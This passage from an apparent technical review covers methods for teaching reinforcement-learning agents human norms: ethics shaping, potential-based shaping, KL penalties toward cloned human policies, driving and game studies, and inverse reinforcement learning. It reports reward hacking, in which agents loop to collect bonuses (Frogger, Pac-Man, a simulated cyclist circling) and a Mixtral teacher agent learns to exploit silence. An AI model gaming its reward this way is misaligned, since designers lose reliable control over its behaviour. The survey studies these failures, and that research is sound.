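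Wu and Lin also concluded that their correction makes exploration less dangerous, since the agent commits fewer violations over all of training. It still has to commit some, possibly many, because it receives the penalty only after the act. In Scheutz and Little's full shopping task, an ordinary learning agent could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in training, such as collisions and shoplifting. Their own agent committed none, because it considered only actions it had seen. This worked because every action in the simulator had a predictable result. If actions can have unexpected results, the agent may end up in a state that no demonstrator visited, where it has no data on what is allowed. A designer using ethics shaping should therefore do the early training in a simulator.

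### Why the correction has to change the best policy

Designers usually add a shaping reward to speed up learning, and they want the agent to end up with the policy it would have learned anyway. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

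F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For any choice of Φ, the policies that are optimal with this extra reward are exactly those that were optimal without it.

This follows from adding up the discounted extra rewards along a route s₀, s₁, s₂, …. The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and so do the terms for every later state except the last. If the potential is zero where the route ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). The total reward of every route from the same starting point changes by this amount, so the best route stays the best.

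The 3-point deduction for each step away from the door, which stops the delivery robot's shuffling, has this form. With no discounting, it amounts to a potential of −3 times the distance to the door. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of the same problem with a simulated cyclist. The cyclist earned points for riding towards its goal and lost none for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

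Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead the agent to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Ethics shaping does not have the potential-based form. Its bonus depends on the agent's action and current policy, and later steps need not cancel it. Because the correction keeps changing during training, no single fixed reward defines an optimal policy.

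A correction that satisfies the theorem is useless for a norm that conflicts with the task. The delivery robot scores 10 for driving past the injured person and 6 for helping. Suppose the designer gives the place beside the injured person a potential of 50. With no discounting, the robot gains 50 points on arriving there and loses 50 on leaving. Helping still scores 6 in total, so the robot still drives past. To make the robot help, the designer has to change which policy is best, and the theorem's guarantee then no longer applies.

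She can keep that protection for the rest of the reward. If she uses a potential to guide the robot towards the door, any change in its final behaviour must come from the correction for norms or from imperfect training.

### Bonuses the agent can collect twice

When the theorem doesn't cover the added rewards, the most common danger is a loop that an agent can repeat to collect more reward. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the added rewards around any closed loop should sum to zero in the undiscounted case. Suppose the delivery robot earns a fixed bonus of 5 points each time it moves to the injured person's side, and loses 2 points by moving away and back. It gains 3 points per round trip, so it could keep repeating the trip and never deliver the parcel.

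The robot can exploit the milk room in the same way. The state records only where the robot is, not which babies it has comforted, so a robot that steps off a crying baby's square and back on again can earn the bonus twice. As the robot becomes more likely to step towards the baby, the divergence falls, and so does the bonus. Once the bonus drops below the 2 points lost on a round trip, the loop lowers the robot's total reward. This may be what prevented such loops in Wu and Lin's experiment, where they do not report any. A larger c_p keeps the bonus above 2 points for longer. A safer remedy is to record in the state that the robot has already helped, and to give the bonus only once.

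Griffith and colleagues turned human feedback into rewards to compare this approach with their own method, and found that the agent could get stuck in loops. In the game Frogger, where a frog has to cross a road, bonuses above one point could trap the agent in an endless loop. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until a ghost came near.

They had argued against turning feedback into rewards. Their method multiplies the agent's policy by the policy estimated from the feedback and chooses actions from the result, so there is no bonus to collect. It did better than reward shaping in seven of their eight tests, which used feedback from a program whose reliability varied. In Frogger, when the feedback was always available and correct, it improved on the agent without feedback by 45% of the maximum possible reward, compared with 11% for reward shaping.

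Wu and Lin borrowed the formula for the human policy but used it in a way its inventors had advised against. They had some reason to, because the program in Griffith and colleagues' tests was commenting on the agent's own task, so following its advice helped the agent win. But multiplying a delivery robot's policy by that of the walkers in the park would send the robot north almost every time, wherever the parcel was going. Wu and Lin's thresholds at least add no reward or penalty in states where people disagree, provided the human policy reflects that disagreement.

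### Norms that depend on what happened before

Some norms depend on the past as well as the present. For example, a robot may walk out of a shop with a bottle of milk only if it has paid. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that IRL cannot learn such norms unless each state already contains the relevant part of the agent's history.

Their example has three states, which we can picture as a kitchen, a corridor and a hospital ward. A robot that enters the corridor from the kitchen must go on to the ward, and one that enters from the ward must go on to the kitchen. If the state records only the current room, no fixed choice in the corridor is always right, because the correct move depends on where the robot came from. For example, a robot that always turns towards the ward will shuttle between ward and corridor and break the norm on every second move.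 A reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state always has an optimal policy that makes one fixed choice per state, so no such reward can make the robot follow this norm consistently.

Arnold and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, so ethics shaping has it too. People who followed the norm perfectly would turn each way about half the time. If the counts were exactly equal, the human policy would be 50–50 and there would be no correction. With counts of 51 and 49, Wu and Lin's formula would make one direction almost certain, and the robot would lose points for half of its correct moves.

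*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tested the objection on a simulated care robot. The robot should give care only if the patient's last signal was one of consent. The patient gives or withdraws consent only occasionally, so the robot has to remember the last signal, but the state did not include it. Ng and Russell's original IRL algorithm inferred a reward from 30 demonstrations, each 30 steps long, by a program that followed the norm. The resulting robot did about as well as a coin toss, doing the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of its steps in each of 500 trials.

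Wu and Lin answered the objection by proposing a queue of recent observations for each state, so that the human policy reflects the latest data. If people stop following a norm, the old records drop out and the penalties disappear. This is useful when customs change, such as when a shop abolishes its one-way aisles. But the care robot's norm never changes. The queue would show carers sometimes helping and sometimes holding back in the same recorded state, and it would not show what this patient last said.

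It is more direct to add the missing fact to the state. The care robot would need only a yes-or-no entry for the last signal. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that a designer who knows which facts to store nearly knows the norm already, and that an agent that stored the entire history would never encounter the same state twice. This reply is strong for norms that nobody foresaw, but weaker for consent, which anyone building a care robot would think of. Their own method infers rules in a logic with terms such as "until" and "at the next step", and it can express the consent norm. But they expected the search for that norm to take a long time and did not report running it on this task.

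*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) extends IRL itself by inferring a *reward machine* from expert behaviour. A reward machine tracks which events have happened and gives rewards that depend on them, so it could reward leaving the shop only after payment. The objection therefore applies to standard IRL but not to every version of it.

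A designer using ethics shaping can also add memory by counting human actions separately for each combination of situation and remembered fact. This requires more data, because the recorded actions are divided among more states. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten of them can multiply it by 1,024.

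## Keeping a reward-driven agent close to human behaviour

Ethics shaping counts human actions separately in each state. This stops working when a state is a camera image or the positions and speeds of 30 cars, because almost no state occurs twice. A designer can instead clone the human policy by training a neural network to predict the recorded actions. The network gives a probability for every action in any state, including unrecorded ones.

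The clone does not control the robot. The designer freezes it and trains a separate agent to maximise the discounted sum of

r(s, a) − β × KL(π ‖ π_H)

Here r is the task reward, π is the agent's policy and π_H is the cloned human policy. The KL divergence measures how much the two policies differ in the agent's current state, and β sets the size of the penalty for departing from human behaviour. At β = 0 the agent ignores the human policy, and as β grows it copies that policy more closely. This method is called KL regularisation.

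### A forbidden shortcut at three prices

Suppose a delivery robot can cut through a private garden. The shortcut earns 1 point more than the detour, and people take it 2% of the time. For a single choice like this, the best policy multiplies each action's human probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The robot's odds of taking the shortcut are therefore e^(1/β) times the human odds of 2 to 98.

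| β | Odds multiplied by | Agent takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5% of the time |
| 0.25 | 55 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.8% |

The multiplier is above 1 for every β, so the agent always takes the shortcut more often than people do. Keeping the shortcut rate below 3% would require a β of about 2.4, which would also hold the agent closer to human habits in everything else. The penalty rules out an action completely only if the model of human behaviour gives it a probability of exactly zero, which neural networks seldom do.

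This penalty has no thresholds, so it also reflects mild preferences. In the park, where the smoothed shares were 58% for north, 25% for east and 8% for south, the penalty is 0.8β higher for going east than for going north, and 1.9β higher for going south. Unlike in ethics shaping, the training goal stays fixed, because π_H does not change.

### A second reward that nobody infers

The penalty has a close connection with IRL. It splits into two parts:

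−β × KL(π ‖ π_H) = β × (average of log π_H(a|s) over the agent's actions) + β × (entropy of π)

The agent receives β log π_H(a|s) for each action, plus a bonus for the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices.

Now suppose people are pursuing a hidden reward r_H and choose *softmax-optimally*, meaning that they usually pick good actions but sometimes pick worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q_H(s, a)/α). Q_H(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing in the same way:

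Q_H(s, a) = r_H(s, a) + γE[V_H(s′)]

The temperature α is lower for people who choose the best action more reliably. V_H(s) is the value of being in state s, defined as α log Σ e^(Q_H(s, a)/α), with the sum running over all actions. Dividing e^(Q_H/α) by e^(V_H/α) makes the probabilities add up to one, and taking logarithms gives

log π_H(a|s) = (r_H(s, a) + γE[V_H(s′)] − V_H(s)) / α

Multiplying by β turns the first term into (β/α)r_H. The other two terms form a potential-based reward with potential (β/α)V_H. Its intermediate values cancel along any trajectory, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent therefore maximises the task reward plus (β/α)r_H and the entropy bonus, even though nobody has inferred r_H.

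The garden shortcut shows how the two rewards combine. If α = 1, people who take the shortcut 2% of the time act as if they value the detour about 3.9 points (log 49) more than the shortcut. At β = 1, this preference outweighs the 1 point the agent gains from the shortcut, leaving the shortcut 2.9 points worse. At β = 0.25, the preference counts for only 0.97 points, which nearly cancels the 1 point gained, so the agent chooses almost at random.

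In *Residual Q-Learning*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version of this result. Their algorithm uses the added reward and log π_H to learn only how much that reward changes each action's value. It needs neither r_H nor α, which combines with the weight on the hidden reward into one number that the designer sets. The designer can also weight the entropy bonus separately, whereas a plain KL penalty gives the entropy bonus and log π_H the same weight, β. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also interpret the KL penalty in terms of rewards.

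*Residual Q-Learning* tested the method on four simulated tasks, including parking a car. In the parking task, the existing policy provided the basic ability to park, and the added reward penalised touching the lines of the parking space. An imitation-trained policy parked successfully in 71% of episodes and avoided the lines in 11%. After customisation, it parked successfully in 84% and avoided the lines in 66%. The policy had imitated another program rather than people, so the experiment tests the algebra but not the assumption about human choices.

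The same experiments show that a correct objective can still be hard to optimise. When Li, Tang and colleagues put the KL penalty directly into the reward, a standard algorithm failed to learn to park well. They also applied the penalty at each update but left future penalties out of the estimated value of an action. This did much worse than their own method on the parking task, because the agent did not plan ahead to avoid situations that would force it to depart from the original policy.

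### Where the equivalence fails

The cancellation assumes that an action has the same consequences for the robot as for the people in the records. A person can step off a kerb easily, but a wheeled robot may tip over. The clone still gives stepping off a high probability, because that probability reflects where a person would have ended up. The potential terms then no longer cancel, and a robot that tips over is rewarded as if it had landed safely.

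In states the records do not cover, the network's value for log π_H is only an extrapolation. Li, Tang and colleagues point out that the clone has to be accurate in the states the new agent reaches, which may differ from those the demonstrators reached. The penalty is therefore less reliable when the task reward leads the agent to states unlike those in the records.

An overconfident clone causes a different problem, because it makes the penalty for small departures too large. For continuous actions such as steering, designers often use a bell curve centred on the predicted action. The penalty then grows with the squared distance from that prediction divided by twice the variance. A departure of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the divergence if the variance is 0.01, but 5 if it is 0.001. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested variances across this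 range and found that the smallest values made the penalty extremely large and training unstable.

People may also not be softmax-optimal for anything they value. The algebra still holds, because any policy that gives every action some probability is softmax-optimal for the reward α log π_H. But this reward only describes people's habits, including their mistakes. If 43% of drivers in some state exceed the speed limit, the agent's penalty for speeding is only 0.28β larger than for complying, whether the drivers meant to speed or failed to notice the sign.

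The hidden reward also includes people's own goals. A policy cloned from joggers reflects their wish to keep running, and the agent will partly pursue that goal. A designer using general behaviour data can reduce the problem by giving the clone each person's destination as an input, so that it predicts how someone going there would act. This works only if the records show where people were going.

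### Driving with a little human data

The best evidence comes from driving, where researchers can write a simple task reward but struggle to specify everything that makes driving acceptable to others. These studies use human demonstrations, so they do not test Wu and Lin's argument about using data from people with unrelated goals.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their reward only penalised getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. They combined it with a term that raises the probability of the recorded action in each recorded state, whereas a KL penalty applies in the states the agent visits. In states far from the data, their agent relies mainly on the reward.

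They compared this agent with reinforcement learning alone, cloning, and MGAIL, an adversarial imitation method they group with IRL. The results below are for agents trained on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Route progress compared with the recorded car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
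| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Task reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Task reward plus human data | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a known reward with human data and a relative of IRL, and neither method was better on every measure. The known reward cut failures by 38% in the hardest segments, where human examples are scarce. Over all segments, MGAIL made more progress and failed slightly less often, although the difference in failures was about the size of the variation between training runs. Both methods used the same driving data, so the known reward did not reduce the amount of human data used.

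Lu and colleagues also examined 40 failures from each of these two methods. Seven of the combined agent's failures came from wrongly moving into another lane, compared with none of MGAIL's. Their reward omitted rules such as staying in lane, so the agent had to learn them from the human data. Another 15 of the combined agent's failures occurred because the other vehicles in the simulator replayed their recorded movements and could not react.

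Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, used far less data, just 200 nine-second scenes totalling 30 minutes. They first cloned a human policy, then trained agents by *self-play*, in which copies of one policy control all the cars, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and a small KL penalty. The reward had no terms for lanes or safe distances, but a car that crashed or left the road disappeared and could no longer earn the point.

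Self-play can produce cars that cooperate well with their own copies but badly with people. In 10,000 new scenes where copies controlled every car, the penalty reduced collisions from 8.9% to 6.4%. When the agent controlled one car among replayed human drivers, the penalty reduced collisions from 27.3% to 14.7% and raised the share of cars reaching their destination from 67% to 76%. The clone alone collided about as often as the penalised agent, but reached its destination only 44% of the time. The study's headline success rate of 93% comes from the 200 training scenes, and the rate in new scenes was 87%.

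On the training scenes, the penalty also brought the cars' paths about 60% closer to the recorded ones and lowered the share of cars reaching their destination by about one percentage point. The trained agents did not copy every error in the data. They went off the road 2–4% of the time, compared with more than 12% when the recorded actions were replayed in the simulator.

### Larger models and longer simulations

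In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) replaced the small clone with a large traffic model trained on human driving. They trained agents for a billion environment steps and scored their realism with Waymo's benchmark, which compares simulated traffic with recordings. Self-play alone scored 0.710, Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method 0.716 and SPACeR 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766, but the SPACeR agent was about 50 times smaller and ran about 10 times faster.

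*SPACeR* also tested the two parts of the penalty. Rewarding the agent for actions that were likely under the human model, without the entropy bonus, made its behaviour less varied and improved realism only a little. The full KL penalty raised realism while preserving variety. The human model did not have to be very good. An agent trained with a small model that scored only 0.636 reached 0.732.

Waymo's score measures similarity to recorded driving, not driving quality. Chang and colleagues describe a recorded car that turned into a car park. Their agent drove straight on without leaving the road and got a low map score for it. Agents can also score better by reproducing collisions that appear in the recordings because of sensor noise.

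Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data the penalty needs. They trained each agent for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving. The agent received 1 point for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The table shows how often the agent caused a collision in 10,000 new scenes with replayed human drivers. The imitation model in the last column was trained without self-play.

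| Human driving data | Self-play with KL penalty | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% (no penalty) | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | 1.6% |

The comparison with unpenalised self-play best isolates the effect of the human data, because both agents had the same simulated experience. Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds, and more data brought no clear further gain. The remaining collisions were also milder, with 2% exceeding 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without the penalty. The penalised agents were also less hurried, averaging 64 steps per trip instead of 38.

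The penalty made some results worse. With 30 minutes of data, cars left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6% without the penalty. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's agents, driving among replayed human drivers, left the road in 9.3% of tests with the penalty and 7.0% without it. The clone is a likely cause, since it left the road in 19% of the same tests.

The method also used recorded information beyond the 30 minutes of human driving data, because the simulator took its roads, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues say this information costs much less to collect than human driving data. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the penalised agents still caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time. Nobody drove alongside them on a real road, so their effect on people who can react is untested.

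### The order of the two policies matters

Cornelisse's two studies used KL(π_H ‖ π), while the derivation above requires KL(π ‖ π_H). They also added the penalty to the training loss at each step instead of including future penalties in the value of an action. Their results therefore support keeping agents close to human behaviour, but do not confirm that the agents were pursuing a hidden human reward.

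The order of the two policies can matter a great deal for norms. With the human policy first, the agent is penalised mainly for neglecting things people do, and much less for doing things people avoid. At β = 1, it would take the garden shortcut 14% of the time, compared with 5% when its own policy comes first. If people never took the shortcut, an agent with its own policy first would never take it either, but with the human policy first and β = 0.25, it would take it 75% of the time. A designer who wants the agent to avoid what people avoid should therefore put the agent's policy first.

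### Games: stronger play that still resembles people

In games, the task reward is winning, and researchers can check how human an agent is by testing how well it predicts people's moves. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added search to a cloned human policy instead of training a new one. Their programs looked ahead before each move and balanced the expected result against divergence from the cloned policy.

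The chess clones each learned from about 10 million games, and the Go clone from about 73,000 professional games. Looking ahead raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for strong chess players and from 57.8% to 58.5% in Go. The programs that looked ahead also won more than 85% of their games against the clones. People plan ahead too, so adding the goal of winning can correct a clone that has learned their habits but not enough of their planning.

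The results for Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and conflict, bear more directly on cooperation. Jacob and colleagues used the version without spoken or written negotiation. With β = 0.1, their program scored 1.4 times as much as the clone and predicted human moves about as accurately. With a smaller penalty, β = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without the penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better, perhaps because it had to play alongside agents that behaved like people.

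In this study, the order of the two policies did not seem to matter much. The chess and Go programs in effect put the human policy first, and the Diplomacy program put it second. But predicting moves is a weak test of whether a program follows human norms, because it can match most human moves and still commit the rare act that everyone avoids.

### A penalty the agent pays only once

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL penalty can fail because the designer measures divergence from a prediction of human behaviour rather than from the behaviour itself. Suppose a trusted courier never throws parcels, but a model trained to imitate the courier gives throwing a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule it out. A robot that throws 1% of its parcels matches the model and incurs no penalty, even though its KL divergence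 from the real courier is infinite.

The problem is worse in new situations. Suppose a predictor assigns some probability to every computable explanation of the courier's behaviour, and more to simpler ones. One explanation is that she always delivers carefully. Another is that she delivers carefully until it first snows, and from then on does whatever maximises the robot's reward. If it has never snowed, both fit the records equally well. The second takes slightly longer to describe, so the predictor gives it a lower probability, but cannot rule it out.

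If the extra clause takes 20 bits to describe, the predictor gives it a probability of roughly one in a million. When it snows, the robot can act on that explanation for a total KL divergence of about 14 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), which is a penalty of about 14 points at β = 1. Once the robot has started behaving this way, the predictor assigns a high probability to it continuing, so the penalty grows little after that. If the new behaviour earns one extra point per step, the gain offsets the penalty in about 14 steps.

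Cohen and colleagues prove that this limit on the penalty does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved or how long the agent continues. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly. The argument is strongest for predictors that use the whole history. The clones in Cornelisse's driving studies use only the current observation, so an agent that persists in odd behaviour generally keeps incurring the penalty. However, these clones can still be badly wrong about unfamiliar scenes.

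The theory describes an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and received more reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive. The agent could depart from Mixtral's predictions by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. They had first tried a fixed penalty for departures, but it either became negligible once the agent found a high-scoring strategy or stopped the agent from learning.

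With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, which earned the agent a neutral reward of 0.5 each time. The agent also shortened the spacing between turns to fit in more of these silences. Most of the divergence came at the beginning. With 10 nats, the agent followed the same strategy less consistently. A language model judge preferred the original Mixtral teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

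A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from people than from the model of them. The experiment shows that an agent can use up its permitted divergence early by adopting a simple, unhuman pattern, then continue that pattern with little further divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise designers to watch the total divergence over an episode, because the average per step can look small. The experiment does not show a catastrophe, or that the silence was simple *because* it maximised reward, as the theory would imply.

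### Asking for help instead of guessing

One proposed remedy is a more cautious predictor, which keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60% to a courier stopping beside an injured person, and the rest to driving past. The cautious predictor gives stopping 60% and driving past 10%. The remaining 30% reflects disagreement between the models, and the robot can use it to ask a person for help.

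If one of the plausible models is correct, the cautious predictor never overstates the probability of an action. Limiting divergence from the predictor is therefore at least as strict as setting the same limit on divergence from the real demonstrator. If the courier would never throw a parcel, the correct model assigns throwing zero probability, so the robot cannot throw one. In theory, the robot's need for help also fades over time.

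Nobody has tested this remedy in practice, because computing the full set of plausible models is intractable. A designer could train several clones and compare them, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the clones might miss the same possibility. The robot also needs someone available to answer, and a delivery robot that meets an injured person may not be able to wait long.

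A simpler precaution is to penalise known dangers in the task reward, as the driving studies did with collisions. Li, Tang and colleagues recommend adding such common-sense objectives when the cloned policy is weak. The penalty discourages crashes even where the clone's predictions are not useful, but the designer has to think of each danger in advance.

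## Inferring the whole reward from demonstrations

A designer who has no task reward, or does not trust the one she has, can infer one with IRL. Most methods run the same loop:

1. Choose what the reward may depend on, either a list of features or the inputs to a neural network.
2. Guess a reward.
3. Train a policy on it.
4. Compare the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations.
5. Adjust the reward to reduce the difference, then return to step 3.

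The methods differ mainly in how they compare and adjust.

### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state, such as whether the car has just hit another, and w is the list of weights. The average discounted total of each feature under a policy π is

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)]

and the policy's expected score is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature totals therefore get the same score, whatever the weights are. If the totals are within a distance ε of each other, the scores differ by at most ε for any w of length 1 or less. This is why the algorithm can do nearly as well as the expert without finding her true reward, provided the features cover what she cares about.

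Suppose nine in ten couriers stop for the injured person, which takes four extra steps. Without discounting, the couriers' trips average 13.6 time steps, 1 delivery and 0.9 people helped. The robot starts with a policy of driving straight past, for which the corresponding totals are 10, 1 and 0. In the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two versions, the first guess at the weights is the difference between these two sets of figures.

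| Guess | Per time step | Per delivery | Per person helped | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.9 | help, then wander until a 100-step time limit |
| 2 | −0.009 | 0.04 | 0.86 | help, then deliver |

The algorithm's first guess at the reward is bad because it rewards taking longer, simply because the couriers took longer than the robot. The algorithm then finds the mixture of the two policies so far that comes closest to the couriers, and uses the remaining difference as its second guess. The resulting policy helps and delivers in 14 steps. If the robot follows this policy on nine trips in ten and drives past on the tenth, it matches the couriers' totals exactly. The designer can also look through the policies and keep only the one that helps.

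Under the second guess, helping one person is worth about 21 deliveries. The weights only had to produce a useful policy, and nothing in the demonstrations supports that figure.

### Making trips more likely the better they are

Many different mixtures of policies can match the same totals, and feature matching gives no reason to prefer one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probabilities that match the totals and are otherwise as even as possible. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a whole trip ζ is then

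P(ζ|θ) = e^(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where f_ζ is the trip's feature totals, θ is the list of weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Trips with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of a trip by e, or about 2.7.

The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded trips most likely. To improve its current weights, it moves them in the direction

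f̃ − Σ P(ζ|θ) f_ζ

which is the average totals in the demonstrations minus the totals that the model predicts. If people help more often than the model predicts, the weight on helping rises. When the two sides agree, the weights stop changing.

The couriers help with odds of 9 to 1, so a trip with a stop must be worth log 9, or about 2.2 points, more than a trip without one. If each step takes away 1 point, the four extra steps take away 4, so helping must be worth about 6.2. This is far more believable than 21 deliveries, but it depends on the assumption that people choose worse trips exponentially less often. Ziebart and colleagues also need an approximation when actions have random results.

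### Training the reward against a classifier

Both methods above solve the robot's whole problem again after every change to the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train the reward and the policy side by side instead. A classifier looks at a single move, from state s by action a to state s′, and estimates the probability that it came from the demonstrations rather than from the agent:

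D(s, a, s′) = e^f(s, a, s′) / (e^f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

The classifier learns the function f, and π is the agent's current policy. The agent receives a reward of log D − log(1 − D) for each move, which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The classifier then trains on the agent's new moves, and the process repeats.

Suppose people brake at a crossing 80% of the time and the agent only 20%. A well-trained classifier has e^f = 0.8 for braking, so D = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, and the agent gains log 4, or about 1.4 points, when it brakes. Once the agent brakes as often as people do, D is one half and the gain is zero. Generative adversarial imitation learning, the relative of IRL in the earlier BabyAI comparison, leaves no usable reward at this point because its classifier outputs one half everywhere. Fu and colleagues' classifier still contains f, which they split into two parts:

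f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

They keep g as the reward and discard h because different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

### Why the demonstrations fit many rewards

A path has two spots, one in the sun and one in the shade. Each minute a walker chooses left or right. From either spot, left leads to the sun and right leads to the shade. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the walker always goes right and we assume only that she acts optimally, any reward that is at least as high in the shade as in the sun fits her behaviour. She might get 1 point a minute in the shade and none in the sun, or 100 and none, or −4 and −5. The zero reward also fits, though it gives an agent no reason to prefer any action.

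Now suppose that she goes right 90% of the time from both spots, and that she chooses softmax-optimally with a temperature of 1, as in the maximum-entropy model. The log of her odds is then γ times the difference in value between the two spots. Since both spots offer the same two moves, their values differ only by the difference in reward, so

r(shade) − r(sun) = (log 9)/0.9 ≈ 2.44

This rules out the zero reward, under which she would have gone left half the time. Her choices still don't determine the two rewards exactly. Adding the same number to both would leave her behaviour unchanged, and assuming a temperature of 2 instead of 1 would double the inferred difference between them to 4.88.

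The added number is usually harmless, but it can change which behaviour is best in a task the agent can end. The delivery robot loses a point per step. If an inferred reward adds 2 points per step, the robot gains a point per step instead and, with no discounting, does best by never arriving.

The larger problem is that the walker may not care about shade and may just like turning right. A reward of 2.2 points for going right, with nothing for either spot, predicts the same 90%. The two rewards differ by a potential-based term, which cannot change the best policy, so we can't tell them apart however long we watch her on this path.

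The ambiguity does no harm if the robot will work on the same path, because both rewards train the same behaviour there. It matters on a second path where the shade is on the left. An agent that learned to value shade goes left, and an agent that learned to value turning right walks into the sun. The designer has two ways out:

- **Watch people on both paths.** If the walker goes left on the second one, she likes shade. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, credit Amin and Singh with the general result. Observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of transitions fixes the reward, apart from an added constant and a positive scale factor.
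- **Forbid rewards for actions.** If the reward can depend only on where the walker is, shade is the only explanation left. Fu and colleagues do this by making g a function of the state alone, while h absorbs the potential-based term. They prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, if the true reward also depends only on the state, actions have predictable results, and the states are sufficiently connected.

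The restriction means the designer doesn't need a second set of recordings, but it is an assumption and may be false. If the walker likes turning right, the method will wrongly infer a liking for shade. Norms often concern actions, such as throwing a parcel. A designer who forbids rewards for actions has to record their results in the state, for example whether the parcel is damaged.

### Separating values from mistakes

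So far the walker has been good at getting what she wants. Suppose instead that a courier drives past an injured man. She may not care about him, may not have seen him, or may have wrongly assumed that an ambulance was coming. A robot that learns from this not to care will drive past even when it sees him clearly.

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person as a pair: a reward R, and a *planner* p that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of her biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R), and many pairs give the same result. For any policy at all, three of them are easy to write down:

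- The person values nothing, and her planner follows the policy out of habit.
- She gets a point for each thing she does and none for anything else, and her planner always takes the best immediate option.
- She loses a point for each thing she does, and her planner always takes the worst immediate option.

More generally, behaviour stays the same if we flip the sign of the reward and also make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given. Observing behaviour in more environments does not help, because someone who loves the sun but reliably picks the worse option will walk into the shade on both paths.

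Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The three strange pairs do well on this measure because a program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of them. A believable account of the courier also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were, which takes more lines. Flipping both signs in the believable account adds almost nothing to its length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish her values from their opposites.

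The proof covers the strange pairs and the flipped signs, for any programming language that needs only a few extra lines to express them. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that every believable account is long. In support, they note that describing human bias takes a lot of detail and that people disagree a great deal about what is rational. They grant that IRL can work well on many well-specified problems, but deny that a more powerful algorithm or more data could remove the need for an assumption about mistakes.

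The main reply is to supply that assumption. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, explicitly describe particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and overvaluing immediate rewards, and infer them together with the preferences. Others start with a nearly rational planner and let it adapt to systematic errors in the data.

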